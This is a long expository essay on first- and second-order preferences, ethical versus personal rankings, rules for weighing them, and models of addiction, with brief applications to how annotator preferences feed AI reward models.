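Changing the menu distinguishes the two smokers. Suppose Ana judges herself by the best option available. Smoking when she could have abstained is worth 11 − 4, or 7. If smoking is the only option, she gives nothing up and feels no guilt, so it is worth 10. She would pay to have the choice taken away, while the other smoker wouldn't care. But she might also feel guilty about removing the choice, so her decision between menus isn't clear evidence either.

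Her ideal is also hard to infer from her choice of menu. Ji notes that a well-known model of temptation, which Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published in 2001, is a special case of his formula. In their model, $v$ measures temptation, and the last term is the effort of resisting it. The same numbers would then also describe a woman who thinks smoking is best, is tempted to abstain, and avoids the option of abstaining because resisting it is tiring. Her choices between menus would be identical, so we could infer from them that she has two scales, but we would need other evidence to call one of them her ideal.

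Ji also proposes an experiment in which participants judge preferences rather than outcomes. Several people each divide money between themselves and a stranger. A new participant sees what each of them chose, and from which menu, then picks one of them to divide money with him. He should favour someone who chose an equal split over a selfish one, and avoid someone who did the reverse. Those who had only one option should rank in between, however much the stranger received, because they revealed no preference. This tests the axioms directly, but the participant judges other people's preferences, and only because they affect his income, whereas Ana objects to her own.

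### Strong preferences and preferences worth having

"Preferring one preference to another" can also mean that the first preference is stronger. In this sense, the preference for water over gasoline ranks above the preference for orange juice over grape juice under Halldén's axiom. As Ji explains, the axiom compares the two preferences using coin tosses. The first is stronger if the person would rather toss a coin between water and grape juice than between orange juice and gasoline. This tests which gap in utility is larger, using only the tastes the person already has.

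The "second-order preferences" in *ResponseRank* are also about the strength of preferences, which the method infers from how quickly annotators answer. It sorts comparisons by speed and trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster ones. Because some people answer faster than others, it can sort each annotator's comparisons separately. In simulations, it matched the standard method with 61 to 83 percent of the data, so the extra information is useful, but it concerns only first-order preferences.

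Rankings of whole rankings can be ambiguous too. Sen suggested asking people to order rankings by closeness to their own welfare ranking, to find out how large the gaps in their welfare are. *Measuring Differences of Opinion* (Nana Noumi, Pongou and Tchantcho, 2025) develops a framework for inferring how people might rank different preference orderings, for uses such as measuring polarization. If Ana orders rankings by closeness to her current one, her current ranking automatically comes first, even though it came last in the table above.

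The two senses can also conflict for single preferences. Suppose Ana takes one second to pick smoking over abstaining and three seconds to pick gum over abstaining. Sorting by speed ranks her preference for smoking over abstaining first. But by her ideal values, that preference is the worst of her reversals, accounting for 2 of the 4 points she loses, and the one she would most like to be rid of.

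## Personal and ethical preferences as two rankings in one person

In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi used only two rankings per person. He distinguished the subjective preferences that guide someone's ordinary choices from the ethical preferences that person has when judging impartially.

### An equal chance of being anyone

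Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism because he is rich under it. This is only a personal preference, which Harsanyi had earlier called a subjective one. It would be a moral judgment if the millionaire chose between capitalism and socialism as though he had the same chance of ending up in any social position under whichever system he chose. He can still know that he is rich, but he has to try to disregard it.

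Suppose Ana lives in a building with two neighbours who don't smoke. Policy X allows smoking on the stairs, and policy Y allows it only in the courtyard.

| | Ana | One neighbour | Other neighbour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Policy Y | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ana personally prefers X. If she had a one-in-three chance of being each resident, her expected utility would be 4.67 under X and 6 under Y, so she ethically prefers Y. With equal chances, expected utility is always the average of everyone's utilities, which is how Harsanyi arrives at utilitarianism.

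An ethical preference in this sense can favor an unequal arrangement. If X were worth 16 to Ana, its average would be 6.67 and she would ethically prefer it. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar thought experiment but judged each arrangement by its worst-off position. By that rule, Y is better whether or not X is worth 16 to Ana. Harsanyi called the rule highly irrational.

The averages mean something only if a point is worth the same to all three residents. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory doesn't guarantee this, because the unit on each person's scale is arbitrary. Shrinking both neighbours' scales to a tenth of their size makes X win by 10.4 points to 7.2. Harsanyi answers that we compare people by imagining ourselves in their position with their tastes and upbringing. Someone who hates seafood, for example, shouldn't judge a fish lover's dinner by their own disgust. He grants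 that no observation can test whether people feel alike once we allow for differences in taste and upbringing. But he thinks we already rely on the same assumption when we credit other people with feelings at all.

Harsanyi also derives the result from axioms. He assumes that everyone's personal preferences, and Ana's ethical ones, satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and that if somebody personally prefers one option and nobody has the opposite preference, Ana ethically prefers it too. Her ethical score for a policy must then be a weighted sum of the residents' utilities, with every weight positive. She can still favour herself by giving her own utility more weight. If her weight is 3 and each neighbour's is 1, X wins by 34 to 30, and if hers is 2, the policies tie. Harsanyi needs a further axiom, equal treatment, to make the weights equal.

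### Sympathy, commitment and welfare

Suppose Ana votes for Y. An economist who infers welfare from choices would conclude that Y is better for her, but whether that is correct depends on why she voted for it. In *Rational Fools*, Sen distinguished two motives. One is sympathy, which is concern for others that affects one's own welfare. If her neighbours' coughing bothers Ana enough to lower X's value to her by 5 points, X is worth 5 to her and Y is worth 6, so she votes for what is best for her.

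Commitment occurs when a person chooses an option that she expects to leave her worse off than another available option would. Perhaps the coughing doesn't bother Ana, but she thinks it is unfair to make her neighbours breathe her smoke. Then X is still worth 10 to her, and voting for Y lowers her welfare by 4 points. The economist sees the same vote in both cases. Sen wrote, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), that people may weigh several things when they choose, and that their own welfare is only one of them.

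In *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, Peacock (2019) finds two types of sympathy in Sen's essay, a feeling and a motive for action. For example, Ana could feel bad about the coughing but keep smoking on the stairs. Peacock thinks sympathy threatens orthodox theory less than commitment does, because a sympathetic person can still be maximising their own welfare.

Sen's distinction only partly matches Harsanyi's. Harsanyi expected personal preferences to include extra concern for family and friends, so they cover much of what Sen calls sympathy. Commitment can also favor a particular group, as when someone makes sacrifices for their union or their town, whereas an ethical preference gives everyone equal weight.

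Hausman (2005), in *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, agrees with Sen that choices are not a direct record of preferences, but argues that economists should keep a single notion of preference and analyse the many factors that determine it. On this view, Ana prefers Y, partly because she cares about fairness. This avoids having to say that she prefers X to Y and also Y to X. But anyone who wants to know how Ana fares under each policy still needs the 10 and the 6, which can't be inferred from her preference for Y.

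### Ethical preferences need not be second-order

Ana's ethical preference for Y is a first-order preference, because it is about where people smoke. She can hold it without having any view about her own desires. She might be content to want X for herself, consider that ordinary self-interest, and still vote for Y.

A second-order preference can also be selfish. Suppose the coughing does bother Ana, and she wishes it didn't, so that she could enjoy her cigarettes on the stairs. Her wish is second-order because it is about one of her own concerns, but it is entirely for her own benefit. A designer who assumed that second-order preferences are the moral ones would build a system that helps Ana become callous. People easily confuse second-order preferences with moral ones, partly because they tend to see someone's morally better desires as more truly that person's own.

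Harsanyi doesn't give the ethical ranking authority over the personal one either. He thought reason could show people how to serve the common interest if they want to, but couldn't show that they must want to. He also gave some value to freedom from constant moral demands. Someone may choose an option with lower social utility, such as reading a novel instead of helping the poor, if the value of choosing freely makes up the difference. Ana can therefore rank Y first ethically without wanting that ranking to determine her choice, in which case she has no second-order volition in its favour.

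### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

If people have both rankings, the wording of a question may determine which one they report. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of US residents about self-driving cars that must sometimes kill either pedestrians or their own passenger. In one, 76 percent of the 182 respondents thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

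Harsanyi's test gives the same answer. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the eleven people has a 1 in 11 chance of dying if the car sacrifices its passenger and a 10 in 11 chance if it doesn't. But the test doesn't fully explain the respondents' views. With one passenger and one pedestrian, the chances are equal, yet only 23 percent of respondents in a second survey approved of sacrificing the passenger.

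The clearest comparison comes from a survey in which 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They did this three times, once for how moral each program was, once for how comfortable they would be with it in other people's cars, and once for how likely they would be to buy a car with it. A program that would kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for buying.

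The gap was also large when 259 people imagined riding with someone else, in particular a family member. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it protected its passengers and 19 if it minimised casualties, though on average they still rated the sacrifice as moral. As with Ana and Leo in their shared flat, each person does best if everyone else makes the sacrifice.

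Bonnefon and colleagues describe the contrast as one between what people accept as citizens and as car owners. However, people's answers about the law, which seems like a question for citizens, did not match their moral judgments. In a survey of 376 people, the median rating for the morality of the sacrifice was 70 out of 100, but average agreement with legally requiring it was below the midpoint in every scenario. Respondents may distrust this kind of regulation, or they may judge the law as future passengers. In the last survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. Asking people to answer "as a citizen" therefore can't be relied on to produce an ethical preference.

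All of these answers were about imagined purchases, and *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys because they may not reflect real situations. But a gap between two answers from the same person is harder to dismiss than either answer alone.

### What annotators are asked to report

Annotators who compare chatbot responses also have to judge from some point of view, and the one they are asked to take varies by dataset. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants chose the answer they would prefer to receive, so they reported their own preference. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators decided which response was more helpful, which directed their attention to the user.

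Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) marked one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, but the options did not specify for whom. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments that agreed most. If one annotator was thinking of society and the others of the user, this filter would tend to discard the first annotator's judgment as noise.

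OpenAI's CoVal dataset allows a direct comparison of the two rankings. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four chatbot responses to questions on which values differ. For each of the 18,384 assessments in the released data, annotators ranked the responses first by their own values and preferences, and then by what would be best for the world.

Eight of 14 annotators, for example, gave the same personal and world rankings of responses to the question of whether people should stop eating beef. Four others only made or broke ties, and two reversed the order of at least one pair. One of those two put a defence of beef as cultural heritage first personally and last for the world. One question isn't enough to tell how often the two rankings differ in general, and people may want to look consistent when they give them one after the other. The personal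 rankings weren't purely personal either, since one annotator marked a response down in theirs for overlooking the wider effects on society.

A person's two rankings would differ somewhat even if both questions were the same. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated their judgments three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 73.9 percent of the comparisons where they had originally called one much better, and in 58.6 percent where they had called it slightly better. Researchers would need to compare the differences between the two rankings with this inconsistency to find out how much changing the question matters.

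The choice of ranking also affects what a result means. OpenAI compared participants' own preferences with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A model that used the Spec to rank responses agreed with people about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the study was designed to reveal individual preferences and may not have captured broader social factors, such as the use of chatbots for large-scale political persuasion. The figure is therefore stronger evidence that the Spec suits the participants than that they think it is best for everyone.

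*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) studied written criteria for a good response instead of the rankings. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. The criteria help explain why someone favours a response, but they don't always separate personal from ethical preferences. For example, a person can want a neutral answer because they dislike lectures or because they think chatbots should not sway the public.

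### Adding up wishes about other people

Adding some people's ethical preferences to other people's personal preferences can distort the total. Suppose one policy gives Ana a utility of 10 and each of her two neighbours 4, and another gives Ana 6 and each neighbour 5. The averages are 6 and 5.33, so by Harsanyi's test all three residents ethically prefer the first policy. But if Ana reports the averages while her neighbours report their own utilities, the first policy gets 6 + 4 + 4 = 14 and the second gets 5.33 + 5 + 5 = 15.33. The second policy wins because only Ana answered impartially.

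The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a related problem. He called a preference about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities personal, and a preference about what other people get external. He argued that counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. If both neighbours in the smoking rule example adore Ana and add half of her utility to their own, X scores 10, 7 and 7, and Y scores 6, 9 and 9. The options tie at 24, although Y leads by 18 to 14 on the residents' own interests. Ana's interests count once through her and half again through each neighbour, so in effect she has a weight of 2. If the neighbours despised her, her interests would count less than once, and Dworkin was especially concerned about this kind of prejudice.

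The political theorist Robert Goodin defended "laundering" preferences, which means filtering them before adding them up instead of relying only on rights to block bad results afterwards. In his 1977 essay, Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. His later *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* excludes all external preferences from social utility, benevolent as well as malicious, whether or not they remain part of a person's own utility.

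Critics reply that filtering out external preferences discards sincere moral views. Suppose a town is voting on a factory farm, and one resident opposes it because the animals would suffer, while another wants cheaper eggs. The filter removes the first resident's view and keeps the second's. The animals have no vote, so counting the first resident's concern would not count their interests twice. The double-counting argument is much stronger when a preference is about people whose interests are already counted.

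A defender of the filter can reply that moral views still matter at an earlier stage, when people decide whose interests to include and how to combine them. But Harsanyi's theory already fixes the method of combining them. Someone might think Y is fairer to the neighbours even if X is worth 16 to Ana, but that view doesn't affect the total. In *Individual preferences and social justice*, de Vita rejects the idea that satisfying preferences is the ultimate basis of social judgments, and argues for a standard that doesn't depend on what people happen to want.

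Laundering also needs a standard from outside the preference ordering. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a preference ordering mixes values with impulses and social pressure, and doesn't show which of these a filter should remove. A neighbour would cast the same vote for Y out of a wish for clean air on the stairs (a personal preference) or disapproval of smokers (an external preference).

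## Rules for weighing one level against another

A value model that stores both of Ana's rankings still needs a rule for combining them. Smoking scores 10 and abstaining 6 in her current ranking, but they score 2 and 8 in the ranking she wishes she had. Philosophers have considered letting the second ranking override the first, giving it extra weight, and merging it into the first.

### Strict priority for the higher level

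In 1992 the philosopher Alfred Mele suggested a decision theory in which higher-order preferences override any lower-order preferences that compete with them. Under this rule, Ana should abstain because the ranking she wishes she had puts abstaining first. Her current desires matter only when that ranking has a tie.

Strict priority uses only the order of the options within each ranking, so nobody has to compare the strength of Ana's wish with that of her craving. For the same reason, it ignores how much is at stake. If Ana faintly wishes she preferred opera to football, the rule ranks opera first, however much she loves football and however bored she will be at the opera.

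Mele also argued that a higher-order desire is not a decisive judgment about what to do. Donald Bruckner, who criticised the priority rule in 2011, found the two claims hard to reconcile. If wishing for a preference does not amount to judging that one should act on it, there must be some other reason for the wish to override all lower-order desires. Bruckner discusses a woman called Kara, who wishes she preferred spending money now to saving it. He thinks this wish has little force by itself, and distinguishes it from a fully reflective judgment about whether a preference is a good one to have.

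### Weights and the scale problem

A softer rule averages the two rankings. If the higher level gets a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and the lower level gets the rest, Ana's scores are

$$\text{smoking: } 10(1-w) + 2w = 10 - 8w$$

$$\text{abstaining: } 6(1-w) + 8w = 6 + 2w$$

The scores are equal when $w$ is 0.4. Ana should smoke if $w$ is lower and abstain if it is higher. This looks like progress, since people who disagree about how much authority the higher level has can now argue about a single number.

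But the number depends on the unit of each scale, which is arbitrary. The ranking Ana wishes she had could just as well be written as 4 and 16. Smoking then scores $10 - 6w$ and abstaining $6 + 10w$, so abstaining scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.25. With a weight of 0.3, Ana should smoke according to the first set of numbers and abstain according to the second, though her preferences are the same in both.

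More generally, if the lower ranking favours one option by a gap of $g_1$ and the higher ranking favours the other by $g_2$, the verdict flips at

$$w = \frac{g_1}{g_1 + g_2}$$

Stretching the scale for higher-order preferences has the same effect as raising their weight, so a weight means nothing until someone makes the two scales comparable. The choice of zero point on either scale doesn't affect the ranking of two options, since adding 100 to both options' scores on that scale raises both weighted averages equally.

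One way to make the scales comparable is to rescale each ranking so that its best option scores 1 and its worst 0. If Ana can only smoke or abstain, the gap between the two becomes 1 in both rankings. Abstaining then wins only when the higher ranking's weight exceeds one half, so a mild craving counts as much as a desperate one. The result also depends on which other options are available. Suppose Ana could also walk home in the rain, which scores 0 by her current desires and 5 by the ranking she wishes she had. After rescaling, abstaining trails smoking by only 0.4 in the lower ranking but still leads by 1 in the higher one, so it wins once the higher ranking's weight exceeds about 0.29. At a weight of 0.4, Ana should smoke if she can't walk home and abstain if she can, even though walking home comes last in the combined ranking.

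Harsanyi faced the same problem in adding up different people's utilities, and he proposed imagining oneself in each person's position with that person's tastes. This may be easier for Ana, because she can remember evenings when she didn't want a cigarette. But she has to make the comparison in some state of mind, and she will probably set a different exchange rate while craving a cigarette than she does the next morning with a cough.

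Her behaviour could instead supply an exchange rate. Ji considers someone whose first- and second-order preferences add up, so that what the person gives up for each reveals how much it counts. This measures how much Ana's ideal influences her choices, which may be very different from how much it should. The unwilling addict's ideal hardly influences what she does, though she would say it deserves more weight.

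The averaging rule also fails to account for how strongly Ana wishes her desires were different, and rescaling can't repair this. The 2 and the 8 describe the ranking she wishes she had, so the gap between them measures how strongly she would prefer abstaining if her wish came true. The average would therefore give an idle wish to be a fanatical non-smoker more influence than a desperate wish for a slight preference for abstaining. A better version of the rule would need a separate measure of how much Ana minds having the desires she has.

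### Merging the levels

Bruckner rejects both rules. He argues that second-order preferences matter only for actions that help to change or maintain first-order preferences, and that for those actions they belong in the same ranking as everything else the person cares about.

To build that ranking, Ana scores pairs, each made up of what she does and which preference she has while doing it. The scores that made Jeffrey's theory fit her case will do:

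| | Ana smokes | Ana abstains |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking | 10 | 6 |
| She prefers abstaining | 10 | 11 |

Tonight Ana prefers smoking. If her choice about this one cigarette won't change that preference, only the top row is open to her, where smoking scores 10 and abstaining 6. Therapy could move her to the bottom row, where she would abstain and get 11, one point more per evening than she gets now. Over 100 evenings, the therapy is worth having if its expense and trouble come to less than 100 points. On the merged ranking, then, Ana should get therapy but not abstain tonight.

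The wish to like opera works the same way. It gives Ana a reason to listen to recordings or learn the plots, but not much reason to sit through a performance she will hate, unless sitting through performances is how people come to like opera. The same exception applies to smoking. If refusing tonight's cigarette gave her a 5 percent chance of losing the craving for the next 100 evenings, she would gain an expected 5 points and lose 4, so she should abstain after all.

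Under the merger, a second-order preference can also be outweighed. The bottom-right score of 11 includes 5 points that Ana gains from having the preference she wants and acting on it. If that were worth only 3 points, the score would be 9, and she would do better to keep her craving and skip the therapy. The model needs no weight because she scores all the pairs on one scale, but she still has to decide how much a change of motive is worth in cigarettes, the same comparison that was a problem for the weighted rule.

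An assistant that followed the merged ranking would pass Ana a lighter tonight and book a clinic appointment for Monday. She might reasonably feel that it had sided with the wrong desire. Whether she would be right depends on why she has the second-order desire. If she just finds the craving a nuisance, the assistant has served her well. But if she thinks the cigarette isn't worth having in the first place, the 10 in the top row already misstates what she values, and the merger uses that 10 without correcting it.

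### One more contender

Rules that give higher-order desires priority or extra weight assume that a desire gains authority by being about another desire. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that second-order volitions are just desires, so bringing them into a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". He also asked why someone couldn't have several second-order desires and not care which prevails, just as Frankfurt's wanton doesn't care which first-order desire prevails.

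If a third-order desire has to settle a conflict between lower-order desires, it needs a fourth-order desire behind it, and so on. This regress also causes trouble for the formal rules. Ana might wish that she could smoke without minding, which is a third-order desire. If the highest level always wins, that wish cancels her second-order desire and lets the craving prevail, until a fourth-order desire reverses the result. Weighting the levels doesn't solve the problem. If the series of levels is endless, the weights must eventually shrink in order to add up to 1, so beyond some point a higher level will count for less than a lower one. People usually stop by the third or fourth level, but getting tired of reflection doesn't give their last desire any special authority.

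Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971 and replied that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one first-order desire, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question. Watson called this arbitrary if it means only that the person refuses to continue to higher levels. He added that if commitment settles the matter, the levels aren't needed, since people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, such as not smoking, without taking any view of their desires.

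Frankfurt later granted part of this objection. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, traces his answers through two papers, *Identification and Wholeheartedness* and *The Faintest Passion*. In the first, Frankfurt conceded that a desire's higher order isn't enough to give it authority, and compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once they have no doubts and believe that any further accurate check would give the same result. Likewise, a person who decides without reservation in favour of a desire makes it fully their own.

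Repeated checks of a sum agree because it has a correct total. But if Ana reviews her commitment about the craving next month and reaches the opposite conclusion, it isn't clear what would make either review correct. Rostbøll, citing the philosopher Michael Bratman, points to another weakness in the comparison, which is that people can make decisions they don't identify with.

In the second paper, Frankfurt replaced decision with satisfaction. A person identifies with a higher-order desire if they are satisfied with it, meaning they have no interest in changing it. They don't need to approve of their satisfaction or take any other attitude toward it, so the regress never starts.

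Rostbøll objects that someone who needs to do nothing and has no interest in change sounds much like the wanton. Frankfurt anticipated this and required that the lack of interest come from the person understanding and evaluating their own state. But that appears to bring back the higher-order judgment that satisfaction was supposed to replace. According to *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction*, a critical reappraisal, Frankfurt wanted discussions of autonomy to focus on avoiding passivity in how people care about things. That aim makes Rostbøll's objection more pressing. The reappraisal also criticizes Frankfurt for paying too little attention to the part that language and interpretation play in people's inner lives.

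A person may also have no interest in change for bad reasons. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, discusses David Velleman's point that a depressed person may be satisfied in this sense simply because they lack the will to resist. An addict who has given up trying to quit could also pass the test, and so could someone whose endorsement was implanted by another person.

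Deciding which desires to disown may even do harm. Velleman compares Frankfurt's remedy for inner conflict with the behaviour of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. Velleman thinks this effort to cut himself off from the hatred made him ill. Frankfurt answered that repression pushes a feeling out of consciousness, whereas a person who disowns a desire can remain fully aware of it. That seems right about Ana, who knows that she wants a cigarette. But Peeters suspects that people often identify with the motives they would like others to see in them. If so, Ana's answers to a questionnaire about which of her desires she endorses may reflect how she wants to appear.

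### Values instead of orders

Watson proposed that authority comes from what a person values. Someone's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as making up a good and defensible life. These values and the person's factual beliefs form a system that produces judgments about what to do, all things considered. A separate system moves the person to act, and it overlaps with this one but doesn't always match it.

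His clearest example is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. The player sees no value at all in injuring his opponent, so there is nothing for other considerations to outweigh. By contrast, a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life may still see giving up sex as a real loss. A single utility function that weights every desire by its strength would treat the two men alike.

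For Watson, second-order volitions are usually by-products of judgments about what to do. If Ana judges that she should abstain from smoking, her reasons for abstaining are also reasons to want to act on her desire to abstain. Her second-order volition is therefore evidence of what she values, but it gets its authority from her judgment about smoking, which is first-order because it concerns what to do. Someone building a value model on this view would ask Ana what she thinks is worth doing, and would use her attitudes to her cravings mainly to check her answer.

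This also explains why some disapproval deserves little weight. Watson describes people who were brought up to think divorce wicked and still recoil from it, though they see no justification for staying married. They may express the aversion as a value judgment, but it comes only from their upbringing. If Ana's shame about smoking had the same kind of origin, it wouldn't deserve more weight just because it is about one of her own desires. There may be separate grounds for discounting the craving itself, such as the way nicotine produces it.

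Values in Watson's sense avoid the regress because a person can't step back from all of them at once, and can reject one principle only from the standpoint of others they still accept. This explains why someone must have some values to judge by, though any particular value can still be rejected. Desires can also distort value judgments. Watson noticed that someone with a strong desire may sincerely think its object worthwhile while the desire lasts, but not before or after. He therefore appeals to what a person judges in a cool moment, but a value learner still has the problem of recognising such moments.

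Frankfurt resisted the idea that people always identify with their judgment of what is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes his example of a mother who puts her need for a relationship above what is best, and is glad to do so. Frankfurt also wrote that if he somehow concluded that seeking his children's well-being wasn't desirable, he expected to go on loving them without feeling alienated from that love. In his Tanner Lectures, Frankfurt (2005) treated love, like reason, as a source of both motives and strict constraints. Watson later conceded that a person may freely do something they don't think best because it is fun or thrilling, according to *Frankfurt II*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

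According to the same notes, David Lewis identified valuing something with desiring to desire it, which would reconcile Watson's view with Frankfurt's. People whose judgment goes against their second-order desires are a problem for both that identification and strict priority.

### The Porsche and Huckleberry Finn

The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined a man who wants a Porsche but also wants to be rid of desires for such things. On reflection, the man might conclude that he ought to drop the second-order desire, because it is spoiling his fun. A rule that always puts second-order desires first would then require him to forgo the car, against his own considered judgment.

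A defender of priority can answer that the man has now formed a third-order desire, which outranks the second-order one. That answer is consistent with the wording of the rule. But the man sides with his desire for the Porsche because he enjoys such things, which is a first-order reason. His highest-level desire is therefore based on the lowest level, so the rule has the order of authority backwards in this case.

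Huckleberry Finn is a harder case because he never revises his judgment in this way. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck travels with Jim, who is escaping from slavery, but has grown up believing that helping him is a kind of theft. He sets out to turn Jim in, but when he meets men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim and then blames himself for lacking the nerve to do what he thinks is right. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck deserves credit for protecting Jim. His sympathy responds to the fact that Jim is a person, even though Huck couldn't cite that as a reason, and it is a better motive than his belief that he should turn Jim in.

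Huck would hand Jim over if his wish to be rid of his sympathy had strict priority or a large enough weight. Bruckner's merger does better on the river, since Huck's first-order preference is to protect Jim. However, if Huck wanted badly enough to be harder-hearted, the merged ranking would favor working on it. Watson's theory doesn't obviously help either, because the principles Huck would state in a cool moment are the ones he learned from a slave-owning society. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder locate the agent's point of view in a person's most thoroughly integrated psychological states. Huck's sympathy may qualify if it fits with more of what he notices, feels and does than his official morality does.

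Frankfurt could reply that Huck really does disown his sympathy and that we are lucky it was stronger. He was asking which desires are a person's own, and he never held that the desires people endorse are good. The example therefore counts most heavily against using higher-order desires to determine what Huck should do. It counts less against using them only to describe which desires are his own, though even then it seems strange to leave out his loyalty to Jim.

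### Conflict as a reason to revise

Stanovich, the psychologist who described the smoker John, thinks that no level automatically takes priority. He borrows the philosopher Otto Neurath's image of sailors repairing their boat at sea. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others, and they may be standing on a rotten one. For Stanovich, a conflict between what John prefers and what he would prefer to prefer signals that his preferences lack what Robert Nozick called rational integration, but doesn't show which preference is at fault.

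If John's third-order judgment supports his wish not to want cigarettes, that adds to the pressure to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. If he instead finds that he cares more about smoking than about having that wish, Stanovich expects that he would do little about the habit and that the wish might fade until all the levels agreed. Stanovich also argues that the struggle to integrate the levels makes first-order preferences less stable and more sensitive to context, so people in this state violate the axioms of utility theory more often. A model fitted to John's choices might therefore treat the effects of this conflict as random error.

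A value model that treats conflict as a signal can keep the two rankings separate instead of averaging them, examine what each is based on, and avoid helping with anything irreversible in the meantime. Ana might discover that she mostly likes the company on the smokers' balcony, or that her wish to quit began as her sister's. Either discovery would give her a reason to change one of her rankings. But this approach doesn't settle what to do about tonight's cigarette, so it still needs one of the other rules as a stopgap. Agreement between levels is also a weak test of success, because Huck could reach it by learning to feel nothing for Jim.

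## Cravings a person disowns: addiction and compulsion

Bruckner's merged ranking gave Ana's cigarette its full 10 points because that score fits her choices. But how readily someone smokes may be a poor guide to how much good smoking does them. Two well-known economic models of addiction differ on this point. In one, an addict's choices are evidence of what is good for them, while in the other, many of the same choices are mistakes.

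### Two models of the same smoker

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that addictions, even strong ones, usually result from forward-looking planning with stable preferences. In their model, a person's utility at any moment depends on current use of the addictive good, $c$, consumption of everything else, $y$, and a stock of past use, $S$:

$$u = u(y, c, S) \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = c - \delta S - h(D)$$

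The stock grows with use and fades at the rate $\delta$. People can also reduce it by spending an amount $D$, for instance on treatment. They choose the path of use that maximizes their lifetime utility, discounting later utility at a rate $\sigma$.

Past use of a harmful drug lowers the utility of any given dose, which is tolerance. In an addict it also raises the benefit of taking the drug now rather than going without. That second effect is necessary for addiction but not sufficient, because a far-sighted person sees that using today adds to tomorrow's stock. In the simplest version of the model, using more today leads to using more later only if

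$$(\sigma + 2\delta)\,\alpha_{cS} > -\alpha_{SS}$$

Here $\alpha_{cS}$ is how much the stock raises the benefit of using, and $-\alpha_{SS}$ is how quickly the harm from the stock accelerates. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions.

For example, suppose the stock is just whether Ana smoked in the previous period, and a period lasts a few months.

| | Smokes now | Abstains now |
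|---|---|---|
| Did not smoke last period | 13 | 12 |
| Smoked last period | 10 | 6 |

The bottom row shows Ana's usual scores, 10 for smoking and 6 for abstaining. Smoking has lowered both scores, but it has raised the benefit of smoking over abstaining from 1 point to 4. If she counts each period half as much as the one before, smoking for good is worth 20 (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on) and quitting for good is worth 18 (6 + 6 + 3 and so on), so she keeps smoking. If she had never smoked, abstaining for good would be worth 24 and taking up smoking 23, so she wouldn't start. This is roughly how Becker and Murphy explain why most people smoke either a lot or not at all, and why a stressful event such as a divorce can start a lasting addiction.

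If a smoking ban made Ana quit, she would be 2 points worse off under this model. She had already taken the harm of smoking into account, and the ban would only remove the option she judged best.

Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, start from the premise that addicts' use is frequently a mistake. In a "cold" state, people weigh the consequences of using. Cues such as the smell of smoke can switch them into a "hot" state, in which they use whatever they would otherwise prefer. Past use makes them more sensitive to cues. If Ana plans to abstain and has a probability $p$ of entering the hot state, her evening is worth

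$$W = p\,w(\text{smoke}) + (1-p)\,w(\text{abstain})$$

where $w$ is her cold valuation, including effects on her future. Say that she values smoking at 2 and abstaining at 8 when nothing reminds her of cigarettes, as in the ranking she wishes she had. If the smokers' balcony gives her a 90 percent chance of entering the hot state, her evening is worth 2.6. The ban would raise it to 8. So the same ban on the same cigarettes harms Ana in one model and helps her in the other.

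Ana's attitude to the ban could help an observer choose between the two models. In the cue-triggered model, she would give up as much as 5.4 points an evening to have cigarettes put out of reach. Becker and Murphy's Ana might pay for treatment, since that reduces her stock, but she has no reason to pay for a lock on the cigarette cupboard because she can leave it shut without one. But a wish to remove an option can have more than one cause, as with the smoker who avoids guilt by avoiding the choice.

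Welfare economists sometimes exclude suspect choices from their data, and counting only choices made in a cold state is one example. This method still counts the choice of a smoker who calmly prefers to smoke. But it requires a way to identify hot states other than by the smoking itself, because otherwise an observer could call any choice they disliked a mistake.

### Wanting more without liking more

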